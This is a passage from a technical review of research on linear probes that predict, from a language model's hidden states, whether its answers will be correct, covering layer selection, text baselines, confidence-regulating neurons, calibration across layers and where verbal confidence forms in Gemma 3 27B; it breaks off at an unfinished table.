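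The evidence for a model-specific signal comes from the other datasets. On questions about which country a city is in, the probe trained on trivia scored 0.73 to 0.88, while the text baseline, also trained on trivia, scored 0.66 to 0.71. On arithmetic problems such as 531 times 955, the probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 and the text baseline 0.34 to 0.53. The probe also generalized to the birth years of notable people (0.68 to 0.83). It did less well on Olympic gold medals (0.59 to 0.77), where the text baseline outscored it for one model.

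The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. Choosing a layer specifically for GSM8K raised this to at most 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. But the probe did well on plain sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the problem. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the examples in the prompt gave the final number without the working. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. It may be too early to tell whether a multi-step calculation will succeed when the model has only read the question. Or the signs of success may differ from those for recalling a fact.

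Some evidence suggests that the signs of correctness differ between trivia and GSM8K. With a cutoff chosen on the training data, the trivia-trained probe classified 50% of GSM8K cases correctly, while a probe trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% correctly. The vectors the probes read therefore contain some information about success on GSM8K, but mostly not along the direction the first probe learned from trivia.

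The direction may track confidence as much as correctness. Some models replied "I don't know" despite instructions to answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

### Predicting whether code will work

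*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the method to programming. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems with automatic tests, and passed 40% on the first attempt. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code would pass. Each hidden state has 2,560 dimensions and each training set had only about 355 tasks, so Di Cicco first compressed the hidden states, keeping 95% of their variance, and then fitted a penalised logistic regression.

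The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks. A classifier that saw only prompt length scored 0.657. To test how much the probe relied on length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each dimension of the probe's input from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the probe on what was left. It still scored 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, at least linearly, but other visible features of a task, such as its subject or difficulty tier, could still contribute.

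Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36 of 36, the top fifth of the network. Cross-validation scores barely vary across these layers, from 0.873 to 0.878. Layer 30 (relative depth 0.83) was chosen most often, and layer 29, the lowest recorded, came second. The true peak could therefore be lower, and the study can't show where the signal first appears.

Output limits can also affect the labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that a small reasoning model got 61% of its GSM8K answers right with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the scoring program could read were right. At the lower limit, many answers were labeled wrong because the model ran out of tokens. Di Cicco capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the code probe may partly predict which tasks need long solutions.

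### A signal in two to eight dimensions

*The Confidence Manifold* looks at how many dimensions of the vector a correctness probe needs. It tests 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Each model receives a question with a right or wrong answer already attached, rather than answering it itself, and the probe takes the vector at the last token as input. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question keeps the probe from succeeding by recognising hard questions.

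The table gives the best layer for logistic regression in each model, with layers again counted from 0.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 11 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 35 of 36 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 of 26 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
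| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 of 28 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rises from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 16, then falls slowly to 0.87 at the last layer. *The Confidence Manifold* says the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but this trend depends on the GPT-2 models, which are older and were not trained to follow instructions. The other eight models show no such trend. The best relative depth is 0.56 in the smallest of them and 0.69 in the largest.

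The researchers counted dimensions using partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most closely with the label. They then trained a probe on only the first few directions. Every model scored highest with two to eight directions and worse with more. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B's barely changed. The extra directions mostly add noise, which a probe with few training examples can mistake for signal.

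Within that small space, checking whether a vector is closer to the average vector for right answers or for wrong ones worked about as well as a trained probe. In Qwen2-7B, this comparison scored 0.842 on the full vector and 0.913 on eight dimensions. The layer matters much more than the number of dimensions. With five dimensions, one model's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 depending on the layer. At that model's best layer, going from one dimension to five raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

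Adding the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's residual stream at layer 20 while the model answered lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting the direction raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The model therefore seems to use this direction, or something close to it, though the effect is modest. *The Confidence Manifold* also claims that the causal signal has at most five dimensions. However, the experiment swapped parts of saved vectors and checked whether a classifier's prediction flipped, without running the language model on the altered vectors. It therefore shows that the classifier needs at most five dimensions, but not how many the model uses.

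These few dimensions also differ between datasets. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues may generalize better because trivia covers many subjects, while TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions.

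The scores also drop when the model writes its own answers. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model had generated. The layer profile in the table therefore shows where the truth of a supplied text can be detected, and the model's own mistakes may be easiest to predict at a different layer.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

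A layer curve gives one score per layer, and each score includes some luck. If a researcher reports the highest score on the test questions, the luckiest layer has an advantage. The remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation questions and then score that layer once on the test questions. The difference between the two methods is the inflation:

inflation = (highest test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data)

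Choosing the layer that scores best on the test data can inflate the reported score but never lower it. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this inflation in neural networks that read brain-wave recordings. It averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the best layer on the test data beat the output layer, but the layer chosen without the test data did worse than the output layer. Some of these datasets have very few test subjects, so the inflation is probably smaller for language models tested on thousands of questions.

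To avoid inflated scores, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose layers on questions they never used again. Di Cicco used nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of layer inside each training set and uses the test tasks only for the final evaluation. *The Confidence Manifold* chose layers by their scores on the same held-out questions used for its reported results. It includes a nested check but describes it only for the number of dimensions, so the choice of layer may still inflate its scores somewhat.

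Validation data that resembles the training data too closely can also lead to a poor choice of layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a standard validation procedure to choose layers for probes that detect lying in Llama 3.3 70B. For two of the probes, the procedure chose layers 4 and 5 out of 80, where the probes were weak or near chance on most other tests. A validation set from a different source than the training set would have been more likely to reveal this weakness.

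### Flat curves and missing layers

Di Cicco's curve was flat, and the best layer changed from split to split. In 50 splits, the procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times, layer 33 eight times, and each of the other five layers at least twice. A study with a single split could have reported any of the eight as best. In the trivia experiment, layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B was the original choice, but on other questions layer 16 scored 0.803 against layer 14's 0.802.

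Repeating the choice of layer on many splits, as Di Cicco did, shows how far the best layer moves by chance. The researcher can then report all the layers that are statistically tied. Testing the same pair of layers on many tasks also helps show whether a difference between them is consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that layer 27 did worse than layer 29 on 24 of 25 tasks, which is consistent enough to take seriously. Layers 29 and 31 differed by only 0.002 on average, which hardly matters in practice.

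Another option is to fix the layer in advance. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors on financial questions, AUROC rose until about two-thirds of the way through the network and then stayed level. Always reading the layer at two-thirds depth lowered AUROC by 0.013 in one of the three models and not at all in the other two.

When a probe's performance is nearly flat across layers, the first layer to reach a threshold is a better measure of where the signal appears than the best layer. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also mark the first layer that reaches 90% of the best layer's performance. The threshold is arbitrary, but unlike the best layer, this layer can't shift across half the network because of a tiny change near the top of the curve.

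Researchers often probe only some layers to save computing time, which limits how precisely they can locate where probe performance rises and peaks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues sampled every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. The best layer they report for Llama 3.3 70B is 76, so the true peak could be anywhere from 73 to 79. A second pass over every layer near the rise and the peak would locate both more precisely.

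The curve should also include the raw token vectors, before the first layer processes them. In *Confidently Wrong*, a probe on the average raw vector of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 on the plateau. About two-thirds of the plateau's advantage over chance was therefore available from the words of the answer alone. Jeon and colleagues used a stricter control, probing a copy of the network with random weights. Anything the probe recovers there doesn't depend on what the network learned.

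### Probes that read the question

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly by recognising the kind of question. The model may be good at science and bad at history, for example, or do better on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts success. They gave each question to a separate text model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, with no information from inside Llama.

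Seo and colleagues then took the training and test questions from different subject areas. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC of the probe on Llama's own vectors fell from 0.888 to 0.703, and the AUROC from question text alone fell further, from 0.826 to 0.576. They treat the difference between the two scores as the model's own contribution, which grew from 0.06 to 0.13. This is approximate because the two sources of information can overlap, but it suggests that the probe detects something specific to Llama, though much less than the original 0.888 would suggest.

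How well the question alone predicts correctness depends on the task. In *HARISSA*, a classifier that used only the question scored 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and 0.53 on MedQA. The probe that used the model's vector before the answer also scored higher on BBH (0.81) than on MedQA (0.63). The wording of many BBH tasks shows how difficult they are, while success on a medical question depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

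Text baselines also matter for probes applied after the model has answered. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether long written solutions by two Qwen3 models would end in the right answer. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78. A hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both models. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum.

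The strictest control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so topic and difficulty are identical. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. On one set of questions, the model's token probabilities plus simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But given two attempts at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs, which suggests it was detecting more than difficulty. All attempts at a question must also stay together in either the training data or the test data, or the probe can learn to recognize the question. Kirin reports that an earlier version of the work had inflated results partly because of a similar leak.

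Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question doesn't work for probes that read the end of the prompt, because every attempt starts from the same vector. These probes need a text baseline and test questions on topics absent from their training data. Early layers may already encode a question's topic, so a rise in the probe's score at those layers can reflect the topic, while any signal of whether the model will answer correctly appears only later. Testing every layer on new topics and plotting the probe's lead over the text baseline would help separate the two.

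## What the last layers change, and what earlier layers add to output confidence

A correctness probe can also score well by recovering the model's output confidence. A monitor can already get that confidence from the last layer, so reading an earlier layer only helps if it adds further information. It adds a little in most models that researchers have checked, and almost nothing in some.

### Removing output confidence from a probe's score

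*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much of a probe's score remains after removing output confidence. The probe predicts the loss on each token, which is −log of the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if that token comes next, but 6.9 if the next token is one the model gave a probability of 0.001. The top probability is 0.9 in both cases, so a monitor needs other information to tell them apart.

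The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on encyclopedia text. For each token, record the loss, the top output probability, and the vector at one layer along with its length (its norm).
2. Fit a straight-line prediction of the loss from the top probability and the norm. Label a token 1 if its loss was higher than predicted and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.
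4. On new text, measure how well the probe's score tracks the loss once the top probability and the norm are accounted for.

Step 4 uses a partial correlation. Carmichael replaces every quantity with its rank, predicts both the probe's score s and the loss ℓ from the controls, and correlates what the predictions miss:

ρ_partial = corr(s − predicted s, ℓ − predicted ℓ)

With a single control c, this simplifies to a formula that uses only the ordinary correlations between each pair:

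ρ_partial = (ρ_sℓ − ρ_sc · ρ_ℓc) / √((1 − ρ_sc²)(1 − ρ_ℓc²))

For example, suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss and 0.6 with confidence, while confidence correlates at 0.7 with the loss (ignoring signs). The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for confidence, is then only 0.14.

In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 after controlling for the top probability. Also controlling for the norm made no difference. Adding output entropy as a third control lowered the correlation to 0.211, so part of the probe's signal came from how the model spread probability over the other tokens. Across 14 models, the two standard controls, top probability and norm, removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, with a low of 43.8% in GPT-2 Small and a high of 75.8%.

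The last layer's vector contains more information than the output probabilities show, so Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from that vector and used its prediction as a further control. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where the signal was strongest, this reduced the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. The network could therefore recover from the last layer only about half of what layer 8 added to output confidence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, giving the network up to eight times as many units did not change the result.

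### Models where little signal is left

The table shows, for some of the models, the layer where the signal was strongest. Carmichael treats partial correlations of 0.15 or less as too weak to be a usable signal.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Partial correlation | After also controlling for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 0.69 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17 | 0.53 | 0.300 | 0.144 |
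| GPT-2 XL | 36 | 0.75 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 0.81 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17 | 0.61 | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 44 | 0.69 | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 0.18 | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.03 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

In the two larger Llama models, no layer had a partial correlation above 0.12. Their best layers, 0 and 1, scored only slightly higher than the others. A more flexible probe raised the score for Llama 3.2 3B only slightly.

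The same thing happened in Pythia, a family of research models that share their training data and most of their training procedure. The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of 0.100 to 0.106, while six models with other shapes had 0.21 to 0.38. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the 1B model kept the signal while the 410M and 1.4B models on either side of it lost it. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so it's impossible to tell from this family which of the two matters. Shape alone also doesn't predict the loss of signal across families. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, yet only Mistral kept the signal.

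Carmichael also tested two Pythia models at different points in training. Early on, the 1.4B model had a partial correlation of 0.314. Both models later dropped below the 0.15 threshold. The 1B model recovered, but the 1.4B model ended at 0.106, even though it had become better than the 1B model at predicting text. A more capable model can therefore be harder to monitor in this way.

These results seem to conflict with the correctness probes that work well on Llama 3.1 8B, but researchers trained those probes on answers labeled right or wrong and did not subtract output confidence from the probes' scores. Carmichael measured how predictable the next token of ordinary text was, not whether an answer or a line of reasoning was correct.

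### How many extra errors the probe catches

A partial correlation of 0.3 is hard to translate into a number of errors caught. Carmichael therefore compared two monitors that flagged the same share of tokens, one using the probe and the other using low top probability, and counted the errors that only the probe caught. An error here is a token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens count as errors.

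On GPT-2 Small, with each monitor flagging 10% of tokens, the probe caught 10.8% of all errors that low confidence had missed. A monitor that flagged tokens at random would have caught 8.1%, because it flags different tokens. The probe's advantage over random flagging is therefore 2.7 percentage points, and it falls to 1.9 points when each monitor flags 20%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost no signal by Carmichael's measure, did about as well as Qwen 2.5 7B at the 10% rate (9.7% against 9.8%).

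Carmichael then applied the same kind of probe, without retraining, to three chat models on three question-answering benchmarks. In seven of the nine combinations, the probe caught 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors that confidence had missed, at a 20% flag rate. Carmichael describes this as about one error in eight, but did not compute how many random flagging would catch on these benchmarks. On GPT-2's ordinary text, random flagging at the same rate catches 13.0%, so these figures don't show that the probe helps.

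The probe for surprising tokens performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57. Probes trained on truth labels did much better on supplied answers from the same benchmark. A monitor meant to catch false statements therefore needs a probe trained on them.

### Four places to observe uncertainty

Liang and colleagues ask what a monitor gives up by reading the output instead of something closer to the computation. They distinguish four points at which it could observe uncertainty:

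- **Component updates** are what each attention head and feed-forward network adds to the residual stream.
- **The hidden state** is the sum of those updates, which hides which component contributed what.
- **The token distribution** is the set of output probabilities, which no longer reflect the vector's length.
- **The distribution over meanings** groups outputs that mean the same thing, which discards differences in wording.

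Each of these can be computed from the one before it, so each step can lose information but not add any. The loss matters only if the lost information would help with the task at hand. Whether it would help predict correctness has to be tested. In practice, a probe may even do worse with more information.

Liang and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict correctness on TriviaQA and PopQA, which have open-ended factual questions, and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects. The meaning features came from the model's main answer plus 20 sampled answers, and the other features came from a single pass over the main answer. Each probe with more features included all the features of those with fewer. The table shows the probes' AUROCs.

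| Dataset | Model | Meanings | + token distribution | + hidden state | + component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
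| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The scores mostly rise from left to right, but not by much. Adding the hidden state to the token distribution raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.036 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on the two open-ended datasets. Elsewhere the gain was below 0.01, and one score fell slightly. The small gains for Llama 3.1 8B fit Carmichael's finding that this model has little signal beyond its output. The result for the base version of Qwen fits less well, since Qwen 2.5 7B kept the signal in Carmichael's test but gained no more than Llama here.

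The hidden state helped most in detecting confident errors. Liang and colleagues gradually raised a cutoff on the top probability, keeping only the more confident answers. Every probe got worse, but on the open-ended questions the hidden state's advantage over the token distribution grew. The evidence is weakest at the highest cutoffs, where fewer than 50 wrong answers were left in some cases.

A hidden-state probe could also offer more in practice than the table shows. The table shows what the hidden state adds for a monitor that has already generated 20 extra answers. A monitor that can't generate those answers could still read the hidden state in a single pass. However, the table compares kinds of information and does not show which layer supplied the gain.

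### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Part of the difference between the last layer and earlier ones comes from components that adjust confidence just before the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes a small group of such components, called entropy neurons, in the last feed-forward network. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits.

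They act through the normalisation step, which divides the vector by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Adding to the vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores can still lengthen it, so the division shrinks the part that the unembedding does read. The token scores then move closer together, and the probabilities become more even.

Suppose the visible part of the vector has length 3 and gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0 before the division. Dividing by 3 gives scores of 2 and 0, and the softmax gives the first token 88%. An entropy neuron then adds 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to the rest. The vector's length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, the scores become 1.2 and 0, and the first token drops to 77% but is still the top answer.

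To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation factor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the factor made no significant difference to that change. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change, and nearly all of it for some. They also found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

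*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the role of normalisation in GPT-2 Medium. Disabling the three strongest neurons lowered the output entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, disabling the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is very uncertain, its output tends towards the overall token frequencies, and these neurons move the output closer to or further from them. Unlike entropy neurons, they favour some tokens over others.

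These adjustments seem to hedge against confident mistakes. Neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model's prediction is right and reduce it when the prediction is wrong. In text that repeats an earlier passage, where a model can assign very high probability to the next word, entropy neurons raise the entropy of the output and so limit the loss if that prediction is wrong.

The ignored directions might hold information about correctness that never reaches the output. Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea by splitting the hidden state into directions that the unembedding expresses strongly and those it expresses weakly. A probe on the weak directions alone predicted correctness well, but adding them to the strong directions barely improved the score, so the strong directions already contained most of the same information.

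### Calibration from layer to layer

If the last layers adjust confidence, calibration should change there even when the answer does not. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

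*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to compute accuracy and calibration error at every layer, mainly on MMLU. In Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft, accuracy on humanities questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. Calibration error rose over layers 25 to 28 and fell over layers 28 to 31, so calibration kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Joshi and colleagues also found that shifting the residual stream vector along a particular direction improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

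In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models to judge whether news articles were real or fake. They found the same rise and fall in confidence for every model on all three datasets. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy and came back down in the final layers.

After the correction, the models were better calibrated on the dataset where they were more accurate. Llama 3 8B judged 87% of articles correctly on LUN, with a final calibration error of 0.016. On GossipCop, it judged 60% correctly, with a final error of 0.173. Difficulty here means the model's own failure rate, and the datasets also differ in other ways. These figures measure final calibration, not the layer at which the correction starts.

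Singh and colleagues then tested the models on versions of the articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of other publications, so that fake stories read like a reputable newspaper and real ones like a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and the most damaging set of rewrites left every model below chance on every dataset, but confidence stayed near 0.95. Reading an earlier layer with the logit lens would not have helped, because accuracy never rose clearly above chance at any layer. The researchers caution that the rewritten text may be so unusual that it would hurt the models on any task.

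Both studies used the logit lens, so their readings before the last layer don't include the entropy neurons' adjustments. The model would therefore output the excess confidence seen at layer 28 only if it stopped there. A tuned lens would probably show a smaller excess. Still, the final layers lower the confidence that the logit lens shows, and entropy also rises in the late layers when models work out family relations.

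*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration in English improves steadily up to the output, while many other languages are best calibrated a few layers earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. It proposes that this happens because middle layers represent meaning in a form shared between languages, and the last layers then adapt to English. The steady improvement in English doesn't match the rise and fall that Joshi and colleagues found, so how calibration changes across layers may depend on the model or the task. But for a monitor that handles several languages, an earlier layer may give more reliable probabilities than the output.

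### A readable count and a wrong answer

A wrong answer can also take over in the late layers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

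Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the vector at the last token, using lists of 3 to 15 words. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's R² was −0.17 on the raw token vector and above 0.99 from layer 1 onward. The logit lens showed no numbers until layer 13 of 16, and it showed 8 from layer 14 onward.

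| Model | Answer for ten apples | Wrong answer locks in at | Relative depth | Probe's R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | layer 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | layer 26 of 28 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | layer 24 of 28 | 0.86 | 0.977 |

In each model, a feed-forward network at that layer wrote the wrong number. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that this network overwrites it. The evidence for the overwriting is mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens already showed 12 before layer 14 for all lists of 7 to 15 words, so the leading answer was already wrong for every length except 12. When Venkatesh disabled the network, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and switched to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. Disabling the network should have produced the right answer if it were the only thing keeping the count from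 the output.

The case is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. The lens showed the correct answer, 10, at layers 24 and 25, and the network at layer 26 changed it to 14. Replacing that network's output with its average output on lists of different words gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and answers one too high for lists of 10 and 12. Separating the words with commas or line breaks corrected the count for the list of ten, and the network then pushed the output away from the wrong answer.

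The probe may also have learned the prompt's length instead of the count. Each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so length alone would predict the count just as well. A more readable count also didn't go with a better answer. At the last layer, R² was 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which failed, and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B, which succeeded. The experiment shows that a monitor with the right labels could recover the correct number from a model that outputs a wrong one, but not that the model was using that number.

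Other counting studies also find that the correct count is often still readable when the model answers wrong. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven models and looked only at the lists they had miscounted. A probe on the last layer recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. The probe did not work for counts outside the range it was trained on.

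*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six models on lists longer than they could count reliably. At every layer tested, the readout gave the exact number at most 11% of the time, less often than the models' own answers did. For lists slightly over the limit, the readout from early layers still rose with the list's length, but at the last layer tested it fell as the list grew. A monitor reading an early layer would therefore get a rough estimate of such a list's length, but not the correct count.

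## Where a model forms the confidence it states in words

A model always produces output probabilities, but it states its confidence only on request, usually after it has answered. It could assess the answer when the request arrives, or it could have done so earlier and stored the result. If it stores the result, a monitor could read the model's confidence before anyone asks for it.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested these two accounts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Layers are again numbered from 0, so layer 25 has a relative depth of 0.42.

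### The prompt and the two accounts

The researchers first had Gemma answer questions from TriviaQA. They then put each question and answer into a new prompt, in this order:

1. the question
2. Gemma's answer, typically a few tokens long
3. a newline
4. instructions to rate how likely the answer is to be correct, using one of ten classes and no reasoning
5. the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which Gemma gives its rating

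Gemma can attend only to earlier positions, so at the newline it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. At the colon, it has also processed the request, and the next token is the rating.

If Gemma assesses its answer only when asked for a rating, the newline should hold no dedicated confidence signal, and steering the newline's vector towards high or low confidence should not change the rating. If Gemma stores its confidence at the newline, changing that vector should shift the rating, and should do so at earlier layers than changing the colon's vector, because the information has to get from the newline to the colon. Both accounts predict that changing the colon's vector will affect the rating.

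Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

### Steering, patching, ablation and swapping

To steer the model, the researchers built a confidence direction as in the abstention experiments on the same model, but from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". They applied it at one token and one layer at a time, at 6% or 15% of the vector's usual length. This raised or lowered the rating most at layers 21 to 25 for the newline and layers 30 to 35 for the colon. It had no effect at the token right after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions.

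Patching tests whether a single vector is enough to bring back a lost rating. The researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at one position and one layer, and measured the recovery:

recovery = (patched rating − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating)

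Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. For example, if corruption had lowered the rating from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to 0.27. Restoring the colon recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, with a sharp rise after layer 30. This result is less informative because the model converts the colon's final vector directly into the rating.

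Recovery at the newline was only partial, perhaps because the rest of the signal lies at other positions or because the corrupted answer keeps interfering through them. The test covered only answers that Gemma had originally rated highly.

Mean ablation tests whether a model's ratings depend on a vector. The researchers replaced the vector with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, which removes information specific to the question. This disrupted ratings most at layer 25 for the newline and after layer 30 for the colon. Both disruptions were partial.

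These results leave open whether the newline holds confidence or only a copy of the answer. The researchers therefore swapped newline vectors between questions of similar length. A vector from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating, most strongly at layer 26. Swaps between questions with similar confidence also brought in a vector from a different answer, but they shifted the ratings much less. The newline therefore carries information about confidence that transfers between unrelated questions.

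### Tracing the route to the rating

To find out how the information reaches the colon, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, but at earlier layers, around 22 to 28. Information about the answer therefore seems to reach the newline first and then the colon.

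| Experiment in Gemma 3 27B | Newline: strongest layers | Relative depth | Colon: strongest layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
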